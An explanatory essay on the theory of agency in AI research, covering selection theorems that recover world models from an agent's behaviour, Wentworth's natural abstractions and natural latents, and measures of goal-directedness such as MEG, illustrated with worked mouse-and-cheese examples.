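A mouse that can press only one of two levers, and only once, needs to know which lever is more likely to open the gate, but not how likely. If the levers work equally well, either choice is optimal whether they open the gate 1 percent of the time or 99 percent, so no one could recover that probability from the mouse's choices.

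This result helps explain how a thermostat can work without a model of the house. It has one goal and reacts to the present temperature, so no theorem of this kind requires it to predict anything. The mouse with the lever needs more because it must compare the results of many presses before making the first one.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then tried to recover the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

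Richens and colleagues gave each agent an explicit world model, which it learned from experience and used for planning, and then recovered that model without looking at it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents develop world models without being built to have them. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, the recovered model's error stayed at about 0.155 however deep the goals became, presumably because the agents' own models were wrong. The method seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

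### Average performance and memory

Few real systems could meet a guarantee that covers every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes instead that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, which are bets like those with the lever. It also allows the agent to choose its actions at random. *Normalised regret* is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

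We can infer much about what an agent has learned only from lopsided bets. If one side of a bet wins 80 percent of the time and the agent's regret is 0.05, it can choose the wrong side at most 6.7 percent of the time. If one side wins 52 percent of the time, the same regret allows it to choose the wrong side up to 65 percent of the time, because doing so barely lowers its chance of winning.

From this Nayebi derives a limit on the average error in the recovered probabilities. For n trials and an average regret of d, one version of the limit is about

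1.73 / √n + 1.5d,

plus a small term that shrinks as n grows. With an average regret of 0.02, this is about 0.20 for 100 trials and 0.05 for 10,000. The second part doesn't shrink with longer goals, unlike anything in Richens and colleagues' bound. That is the price of the weaker assumption, since an agent with a good average might know nothing at all about a few parts of its world.

Nayebi also deals with agents that can't see everything, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. When two situations look the same to such an agent, it can only tell them apart by remembering how it got there. Each of Nayebi's tests consists of a series of actions and a prediction about what the agent will then observe. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions on these tests, an agent with low average regret can't treat them as the same in its memory. Under further assumptions, two agents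 that do almost perfectly on the same tests must divide up situations in the same way. But Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, a mouse might be in either of two mazes with identical junctions, where the cheese is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A coloured tile at the entrance shows which maze it is, but the mouse can no longer see the tile when it reaches the junction.

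Suppose a wrong turn lowers the mouse's score by 0.9 points on average, and its score in each maze is within 0.09 points of the best possible. Then it turns the wrong way at most 10 percent of the time in each maze. Since the junctions look the same, the mouse must rely on its memory to choose the right turn. Someone who could read its memory could therefore work out which way it was about to turn, and from that identify the maze correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

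The mouse's memory need not contain anything else about the mazes. If two environments differ but require the same actions, a successful agent can treat them as one. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a memory holds enough information to predict each action's value for a wide range of one-step test goals, it also contains a model of what each action will do next. This is a strong assumption, since a memory that can predict how such tests will turn out already contains much of what a model would.

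### A world model without a goal

All these theorems concern what an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment. They don't identify the agent's goals, because the researcher supplies them. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing side of a triangle, alongside planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy, and their method infers the environment from a policy and a goal.

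The answer is definite because the goal is fixed. An observer of the clockwork toy could always assume a different goal and adjust the assumed beliefs to fit. This isn't possible with the mouse at the lever, because we told it what counts as success. Since the method needs the goal to be given, it could never show whether the toy is looking for cheese or avoiding a cat.

The set-up does resemble the way people use AI assistants, which receive a new instruction for each task. If an assistant can carry out long and varied instructions in some environment, the theorems give good reason to expect it to carry detailed information about that environment. But the worry about AI systems is mostly about goals nobody gave them. An agent that reliably pursued any goal it received would contain an excellent world model but might have no lasting goal of its own. The realist needs a selection theorem about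 goals to say what a system wants when nobody has given it a goal. Wentworth lists whether an agent has goals, and what kind of thing could represent them, as open questions.

The argument about memory can be partly extended to goals, although Yamin and colleagues don't do this and give their agent its goal afresh at every step. Suppose the mouse hears "cheese" or "water" only once, at the entrance, and the two lie in opposite directions at the junction. To succeed, the mouse must reach the junction with a memory that depends on which word it heard. This internal state would track the goal and help to produce the behaviour. It would still be a record of someone else's instruction, but it is closer to what realists are looking for than a utility function that merely fits the behaviour.

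### The lookup table

A system that "contains a world model" might consult that model to work out what to do, or its behaviour might just carry enough information for someone else to build one. Richens and colleagues prove only the second. They say their theorem shows a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

A useful comparison is a book that lists the fastest route between every pair of stations in a country. The book doesn't plan journeys, even though a patient reader could work out from it which lines are slow. A book with many errors would contain less of this information.

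The extreme case is a *lookup table* that lists the right action for every history and every goal. It would pass any behavioural test that a planning agent could pass, including the bets with the lever, but it only looks up the matching entry and outputs it. If such a table is possible, agent-like behaviour doesn't guarantee agent-like architecture. That term usually means something like a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

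*Agent structure problem* therefore makes the more cautious conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

One reason to say "probably" is that the table would be too big. In a world with 20 states, where any state can follow any other, there are 20⁶² possible sequences of 62 observations, and the table would need a line for each sequence for every goal. That is about 5 × 10⁸⁰ lines per goal, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever build or train such a table, so any real system that behaves this well over long histories must compute its actions more compactly.

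This reply works only for tasks that need such a large table. If the goal is to reach a particular state in that 20-state world, the best action depends only on the agent's current state and its goal state, so a table of 400 lines would be enough and easy to make. A system that looks goal-directed on simple tasks can therefore be just a table.

Ruling out the table also doesn't show what the system contains instead. A compact system might have a separate world model and search through it, as a conventional chess program does. Or it might be a large collection of rules of thumb that overlap and correct one another, with no part identifiable as the model or the goal. The theorems are compatible with both, because they set a minimum on how much information the system must contain but don't restrict how it organises that information.

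Another reply is that a table of the right actions for a complicated world would hardly arise by chance, so whoever or whatever filled it in must have worked the actions out. On this version of the conjecture, agent-like behaviour always implies agent-like structure somewhere, whether in the system, in the process that produced it, or in the process that selected it. A wasp that stocks its nest by a fixed routine might be an example, if natural selection did the searching and the wasp only carries out the result.

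That makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for understanding a particular AI model. Training is itself a search for good behaviour, so finding agent-like structure in a model's history is unsurprising. A developer wants to know whether the model searches for ways to achieve a goal while it is running. If it does, it may find new ways when someone blocks the old ones, whereas a model that learned only a fixed routine is more likely to fail when conditions change.

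### What a follower of Dennett can accept

Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept all of these theorems, because they start from successful behaviour and the method for recovering a world model needs only the agent's policy, not its internals. Dennett made a similar point about his thermostat. As its abilities grew, there were fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. The theorems make part of that idea exact, since they give the amount of information about its surroundings that an agent must carry to reach a given level of performance on a given range of tasks.

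These results also limit how freely an observer can attribute beliefs. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent have to be close to the true ones, because the agent couldn't succeed otherwise, whereas an observer could credit the clockwork toy with beliefs about a cat that wasn't there. Two researchers who tested the same agent with the same goals would get the same estimates.

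A follower of Dennett need not accept that an agent has real beliefs only if some separate part of it stores them. By Dennett's 1981 test, even the giant lookup table would be a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicted its behavior. A realist about architecture would say that the table only imitates a believer. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because the table and the planner have the same policy.

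In Richens and colleagues' set-up, the observer still has to choose the states, actions and goals before testing the agent. Once these are fixed, whether the agent's policy encodes an accurate model is a matter of fact. But one researcher might describe the mouse's world in terms of levers and gates, and another in terms of muscle fibres and nerve signals. If the mouse's behaviour met the conditions of the theorem under both descriptions, each researcher could recover an accurate model, and the two models might share no variables. This is consistent with the view of Abel, one of Richens's co-authors, who argues elsewhere that agency depends on a frame of reference.

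## The view that different minds would find the same concept of agency

Two accurate models of the mouse's world might share no variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general form of this problem famous. Two theories can make exactly the same predictions even if their internal structures have nothing in common. A very capable machine might therefore predict everything people do using variables that don't correspond to their goals at all.

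John Wentworth thinks this is unlikely because of how the world is structured. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides the *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
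- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but anyone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle, because noise soon swamps the effects of individual atoms. Chaos also destroys information. When hard balls bounce around a table, each collision roughly doubles any error in an estimate of a ball's direction, so ten collisions turn an error of a thousandth of a degree into about one degree. After a while, an observer can predict only quantities that the collisions preserve, such as the total energy.

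If the world works this way, minds with different interests will need many of the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the hairs never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. A dog chasing the same cat would need the same two facts.

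Wentworth also appeals to how children learn words. A child who has seen one or two apples can usually recognise others, although there are astronomically many ways to sort possible images into two groups. Children must therefore start with a strong sense of which groupings a word might refer to. The hypothesis would explain this, but so would an inherited human tendency to group things in certain ways, which other minds might not share.

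### Why agency might be one of these concepts

In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023), Wentworth calls the intentional stance basically correct but incomplete. If agency depends on who is modelling the system, people will unsurprisingly disagree about it sometimes. But the intentional stance doesn't explain why they mostly agree that humans are agents and rocks are not.

Wentworth compares this to the evolution of crabs. Several groups of crustaceans with separate ancestries have evolved crab-like bodies. Their separate ancestries easily explain their differences, so the puzzle is why they look so similar. He thinks the answer to such puzzles is usually that the world contains some structure that is useful to recognise for a wide variety of goals.

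Wentworth therefore accepts that agency depends on an observer, but expects different observers to agree about it. One reader objected to his calling agency "subjective". Whether something feels hot depends on who is touching it, but the reader thought agents were more like oranges, which would still exist if we knew the position of every atom in them. Wentworth replied that he also thought agreement came from something in the world, so they disagreed at least partly about the word.

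The comparison with crabs is imperfect because the people who agree about agents share a biology. Crab-like bodies are evidence of a common pressure because they evolved in separate lineages. Minds with a different origin would be a better test, and researchers have begun to study whether neural networks converge on the same concepts as people. Wentworth regards convergence as an empirical question and suspects that it fails for "consciousness", a word people use for very different things. He recommends testing for convergence by asking people for examples, since they are bad at defining their own concepts.

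Wentworth's interest in agency came partly from biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, he describes how an *E. coli* bacterium finds sugar. It tracks the sugar concentration and keeps swimming if the concentration is rising. Otherwise it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the bacterium gathering information and making decisions, but their models are equations that contain no goals. Because this language helps them understand the bacterium, Wentworth thinks that something in the equations must correspond to it, and he wants a general method for finding what does.

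He also thinks abstraction explains where an agent ends. Physics contains no fundamental barrier between an agent and its surroundings, but a short summary of what lies inside some boundary may be enough to predict its effects on everything outside. If so, different observers would have a reason to draw the agent's boundary there. Abel and colleagues instead treat the boundary as the observer's choice.

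### What makes a latent variable natural

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since made part of the convergence claim precise. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the example of a gas in a container. Take two small regions of the gas that are some distance apart. The temperature has two important properties:

- It *mediates* between the regions. Once someone knows the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region tell them nothing more about the other.
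- It is *redundant*. Someone can work it out from either region alone.

A latent variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. In a real gas, both hold only approximately.

Many variables have only one of these properties, so they aren't natural latents. A complete list of the molecules in the first region mediates trivially, since someone who has the list can't learn anything more by looking at that region. But it contains too much information to be redundant, because nobody could work out the list from the second region. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, because either region is enough to tell, but it contains too little information to mediate. Even if we know that the gas is above 20 degrees, finding that one region is at 80 degrees gives us new information about the other.

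Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that a mediator determines anything that is redundant. Suppose that M mediates between the two regions and that we can read R off either one, but that M doesn't determine R. Then for some value of M, R could still be either "hot" or "cold". Someone who knows M can find out which by looking at the first region, and they then know that the second region must agree, because we can read R off that one too. They have learned something about the second region from the first that they couldn't learn from M. That is impossible if M mediates, so M must determine R.

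Every mediator therefore contains at least as much information as a natural latent, and no redundant variable contains more. If two people each find a natural latent for the same two regions, each can work out the other's from their own. The two latents contain the same information in different forms, like a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius.

### Translating between two minds

Suppose that Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. Alice wants to guarantee that anyone can calculate her latent variable from Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

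- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts.
- They make the same predictions about those parts.
- Each one's latent variables fully explain how the parts are related, so they mediate between them.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. A natural latent is redundant, so Bob's mediating variables determine it. Conversely, each part of the data trivially mediates, so Bob could use either one as his latent variable. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from each part alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

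The result also holds approximately. Suppose we measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If Bob's variables mediate perfectly and each part of the data leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variables leave at most 2ε bits. If they mediate imperfectly, the error in mediation adds to this bound.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin that could have any bias, with all biases equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Most of this comes from coins that are nearly fair, since with other coins the same side almost always wins both times. The coin's bias mediates between the batches. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most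 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side won. (A more careful calculation reduces this limit to 0.058, because the first batch shows its own winner with certainty.)

### A goal as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to goals, but we can apply it to the mouse's. Suppose each trial has cheese on one side of the grid and water on the other, with the sides chosen at random. The mouse wants the same one in every trial, and an observer initially thinks cheese and water are equally likely to be its goal. In each trial, the mouse moves towards its goal with probability 0.8, independently of the other trials.

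The observer learns little from a single trial. If the mouse goes to the cheese, the probability that it wants cheese rises from 50 to 80 percent, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. Longer batches of trials reduce it much further.

| Trials in each batch | Average uncertainty about the goal after one batch | Most uncertainty that a rival's variables can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
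| 3 | 0.41 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 9 | 0.084 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 15 | 0.019 bits | 0.04 bits |

The trials are independent once we know the goal, so the goal mediates perfectly between any two batches. With nine trials in each, either batch leaves only about 0.084 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so the goal is approximately a natural latent. As with Carol's coin, most of this uncertainty comes from close results. Five-to-four splits occur in only about 8 percent of batches but account for about 70 percent of the uncertainty.

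The last column is twice the middle one, as the theorem requires. For single trials, the theorem guarantees nothing, because there was only one bit of uncertainty about the goal to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into batches for this reason.

Suppose a physiologist explains the same two batches of nine trials by the level of a hormone. If the hormone fully accounts for the connection between the batches, then its level leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about whether the mouse wants cheese or water, which is about the uncertainty of someone who is 97.5 percent sure. We could therefore translate "it wants cheese" into a statement about the hormone, even if the physiologist never talks about wanting.

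The method works only because the goal could have been different. If everyone already knew that the mouse wanted cheese, they would learn nothing new about one batch from the other, and a latent variable would have nothing to explain.

### What the other mind might still lack

The theorem guarantees that someone could compute the goal from the other mind's variables, but not that the other mind has a separate concept of the goal. For example, a machine could explain the second batch by remembering all nine moves in the first. We could work out the goal by counting those moves, but the machine may never have counted them.

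Wentworth and Lorell suggest why it might. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can pass only limited information from one stage of its processing to the next will tend to pass on the goal rather than all nine moves. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. It also wouldn't apply to Dennett's Martians, who don't need to save space.

Even if the information is there, it may be impossible to extract in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a machine stored the mouse's goal in a form scrambled by such a function, its variables would determine the goal, but we couldn't work it out from them. The theorem therefore can't show that one mind would recognise another's concepts. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023 and said that how minds represent abstractions had become his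 main research topic.

Two observers can also share a natural latent and interpret it differently. One might describe the mouse as seeking either cheese or water, and the other as avoiding either water or cheese. Each description uses a variable with two values, and each variable determines the other. A clockwork toy with a switch that makes it follow one smell or the other would have the same natural latent, so finding a natural latent doesn't settle whether that latent is a goal.

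### Choosing what to observe

Chan, Lang and Jenner's main mathematical objection is that definitions of natural abstractions depend on how someone divides up a system. For example, suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint shows which side they are on, so in this description the information is no longer redundant.

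We can do the same with the mouse. One observer records two batches of nine moves. Another records the first batch and then, for each move in the second, only whether it matched the corresponding move in the first. Each record can be converted into the other, so they contain the same information. But moves match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 whether the mouse wants cheese or water. On its own, the list of matches therefore contains no information about the goal, so the goal is not a natural latent for the second observer's two parts.

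Wentworth replied that the structure of cause and effect strongly favours some divisions over others. Things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time, so it makes little sense to define a variable that mixes several distant places. His critics were not fully persuaded, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it.

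Wentworth's reply seems good enough for the mouse, since the trials happen one after another and an observer would need a special reason to record today's moves only by comparing them with last week's. It is less clear which division his reply supports for a thousand copies of a language model that exchange messages in a constantly changing pattern.

Observers can also differ in what they can detect. Suppose someone can see which way the mouse turns but not where the cheese and water are. Since these swap sides at random, this observer sees a random series of lefts and rights whatever the mouse wants, and so has no evidence of a goal.

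Some critics conclude that natural abstractions depend on the observer. One argued to Wentworth that the pressure of a gas is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth answered that caring about the molecule makes no difference because its motion is chaotic. Nobody with instruments of limited precision can predict its position much later any better than they could from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature.

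Wentworth accepts that the natural summaries depend on what an observer can detect, but he thinks capable minds will overcome this limit. People can't see infrared light, for instance, but they can build thermal cameras. He also appeals to the idea behind his "Gooder Regulator" theorem, which is that a mind that finds out its exact task only late has reason to learn many abstractions in advance and to be able to learn others when necessary.

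On this view, an observer who couldn't see the cheese would find a way to detect it if the mouse mattered enough. This is a claim about what minds are *able* to learn, but a mind with limited capacity will learn only some of the world's regularities, and minds with different goals may learn different ones. A developer who tells a machine never to harm people needs to know which concept of a person the machine uses, not only which one it could learn.

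### From one mouse's goal to agents in general

A natural latent for one mouse's goal is not a natural latent for the category "agent". *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's approach, distinguishes a particular ball from the concept of balls in general. The general concept consists of facts about balls, such as that they are mostly round and tend to bounce or roll.

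To apply this to agents in general, we would treat each agent as one part of the data. A natural latent would then consist of facts we could learn from any reasonably large sample of agents. Once we knew those facts, studying one agent would teach us nothing more about the others. Wentworth gives the example of a tree species. Its DNA sequence explains what the trees have in common, and a moderate sample of trees is enough to estimate it. People could tell that something like this sequence must exist long before anyone could read DNA.

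This comes close to a natural kind, a category in which studying some members teaches us about the rest. Agents have no common DNA, but the selection theorems suggest that competent agents might all have to carry certain information about their surroundings. If so, studying some of them would teach us something about the others. But Wentworth and Lorell don't show that agents in general have a natural latent. To show that, someone would first have to decide which systems to include in the sample, because a sample of only mice might reveal only facts about mice.

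Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that agency was "squarely on the clean side" of concepts, and that people just hadn't found the right language for it yet. But he classed it as a mathematical abstraction, like information, rather than a physical one, like a water bottle. He admitted that his probability-based framework couldn't yet handle mathematical abstractions such as the *group*, a basic structure in algebra.

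Chan, Lang and Jenner see the same difficulty, though they suggest that a mathematical abstraction might also become a physical one if enough things in the world have it. Their example is the Fibonacci sequence, which often occurs in nature. The mouse calculation avoids the difficulty because it concerns physical events, but the general concept of an agent may not avoid it.

In 2023, they also found that no theorem yet implied that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions are distinct from one another instead of blending together. For example, we can estimate a gear's speed and temperature from any small patch of it, but we can also estimate any mixture of the two, such as the speed plus a tenth of the temperature. The theorems did not explain why minds would use speed and temperature and ignore the mixture.

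The 2025 theorem gives error bounds for finite data, which addresses another of their criticisms, that many of the results applied only in infinite limits. But it assumes that Bob has variables that mediate, and it doesn't show that learning would produce them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten people work on the subject full time.

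### Is agency a natural kind?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single concept to find. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses Elijah Millgram's view that "agent" is a *family resemblance* concept, as Ludwig Wittgenstein thought "game" was. Chess, football and solitaire resemble one another in various ways, but no feature is common to all games. Mice, companies and thermostats might resemble one another in the same way.

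A different argument from within AI safety is that a person is a messy collection of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and that calling this collection an agent is a useful simplification. People who treat agency as a natural kind may mistake the simplification for what a "real" agent is. They may then see people as imperfect maximisers of expected utility and assume that AI systems will come closer to the ideal as they improve.

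Those who make this argument prefer to see agency as emerging from simpler processes, such as maintaining a boundary, processing information and modelling oneself. They compare it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, in which asking whether someone is still the same person is asking about other facts, such as how their memories and character are connected over time. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how a system makes and carries out its decisions would have nothing more to learn about whether it is an agent.

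Others reply that this sets too high a standard for natural kinds. Many useful concepts in biology have unclear boundaries, and if a category counts as natural because it helps scientists explain and predict, agency may qualify. Many accounts of agency also do not assume that agents maximise expected utility, so objections to that model don't apply to them. Another reply is that evolution and training would make agency a natural concept for anything that can sense its surroundings, move and handle objects, even if the agents they produce follow loose collections of rules of thumb.

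Defenders of natural abstractions can also accept fuzzy boundaries. When AXRP's interviewer asked whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth answered that it lies at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Comparing whales with fish is more informative for studying body shape, while comparing them with other mammals is more informative for studying genes or metabolism. A cluster can have a clear centre without a sharp edge, so a thermostat could be a borderline agent even if "agent" is a natural abstraction. Agents could also form a cluster even if Millgram is right that they have no single feature in common.

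Several clusters would be a bigger problem. The reader who compared agents to oranges expected "agency" to split into several real concepts. Suppose that these include planning and self-maintenance. People do both, whereas a chess program plans but doesn't maintain itself, and a bacterium maintains itself but hardly plans. Since people grow up among creatures that do both, they may find it natural to use one word for the combination. A mind that had mostly encountered chess programs and bacteria might have two separate concepts and none that matched our word "agent", even if it agreed with us about every fact about them.

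## What measures of goal-directedness measure

If a mouse is a clear example of an agent and a thermostat is a borderline one, there should be a way to measure the difference. AI researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, most of them based on Dennett's idea that a system has goals if attributing goals to it helps predict what it does. People disagree about whether the resulting number measures a property of the mouse, like its weight, or only how well someone's model fits the mouse.

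### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* responds to its inputs by some rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* chooses the actions that best serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the behaviour that the observer saw, and Bayes' rule converts these into a probability that the system is an agent:

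P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

The formula is this simple because the observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable on the agent hypothesis than on the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times more probable on the device hypothesis.

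The answer depends heavily on what the observer expects agents to be like. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Assuming that agents never change goals, this path was about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent, but assuming that they sometimes do, the same path was about 700 trillion times more probable for an agent.

Expectations about devices matter just as much. Suppose our mouse goes towards the cheese in 80 of 100 trials, 40 times when the cheese is on the left and 40 times when it is on the right. We can describe an agent as wanting cheese and having one unknown error rate, and a device as having a separate unknown error rate for each side. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the results favour the agent hypothesis by about five to one, because it has only one rate to estimate. But someone who knows about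 clockwork toys might expect a device that turns towards the smell and sometimes sticks, with the same error rate on both sides. Both hypotheses then predict the behaviour equally well, and the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 50 percent however many trials we watch.

Orseau and colleagues also consider more general priors, which favour hypotheses that have short descriptions and need little computation. They found that such a prior could make everything look like an agent, because it penalises the computation done by devices but not the planning done by agents. To correct this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. We can't determine from a system's behaviour whether doubling is the right correction. They accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

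### How MEG works

MEG, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues illustrate with the mouse, doesn't require a theory of devices. It compares the predictions of a goal with random guesses. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the variables. For the mouse, these are where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
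3. For every average score that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for agents at every level of competence and assumes nothing about them beyond their score.
4. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
5. Calculate how much better this policy predicts the mouse than random guesses would.

For a single choice, the policies in step 3 all have the form

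P(move) = exp(β × U(move)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all moves),

where U(move) is the average utility of a move and β shows how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better move more and more reliably. The best prediction for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time has β = ln 2, or about 0.69. With this value, exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is 0.5, so the probability of moving towards the cheese is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

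We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For this policy, that is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guesses, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 *nats* (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

A score of 0.19 nats is about 0.28 bits per trial. Recording 100 trials in 72 bits instead of 100 also uses 0.28 fewer bits per trial, so for this mouse MEG is the same as Dennett's test of how far a pattern compresses the data. It has the same limitation, since MEG depends only on the policy and the clockwork toy therefore scores 0.19 too.

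MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that a sensible measure should have:

- *Scale doesn't matter*. Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Because the number can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, though one could give it a minus sign.
- *The score has limits*. It is never below zero, which is the score for random choices. For a single decision, it is never above the logarithm of the number of options, and these limits add up over several decisions. Ten choices between two options therefore allow a score of up to 6.9.
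- *There is no goal-directedness without influence*. A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off the cliff along the top edge, while the wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. They calculated MEG for the goal they set, and also trained a neural network to look for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour.

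In one experiment, the agent chose some of its moves at random. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 50 percent, MEG fell from 2.4 to 0.2 for the goal the experimenters had set, and from 26.1 to 2.9 for the goal the network found. Both values were close to zero by 70 percent.

In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

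| Squares in the goal | MEG for the goal set | MEG for the goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal generally lowered the score for the goal set, even though the agent was doing as well as possible every time. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better. (In the top row, the network should have been able to match 37.8 by finding the researchers' own goal. It fell short because this kind of search doesn't always find the best answer.)

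### The choice of variables

MEG also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG with respect to cheese is zero. Its MEG with respect to which side it ends up on is 0.69, the maximum.

If the observer considers utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's twitching robot was a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes would therefore reveal little. An observer can also overlook what a system cares about and give it a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as a measure of the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about goals, so a mouse with a low score may still want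 something.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that uses experiments instead of observation alone. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could. But it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

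Their example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right 90 percent of the time. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses, and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, choosing right succeeds only 30 percent of the time and choosing left succeeds 70 percent. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice the change. A clockwork toy whose wheels always drive it right will not switch.

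Another experiment can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right. The researchers make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. MEG can't make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step must score at least as high for that step as for the outcome.

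Experiments like these matter because MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and the cheese has always been yellow. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" then both score 0.69. If we dye the cheese blue and put a yellow ball on the other side, at least one description will fail. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could distinguish true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones.

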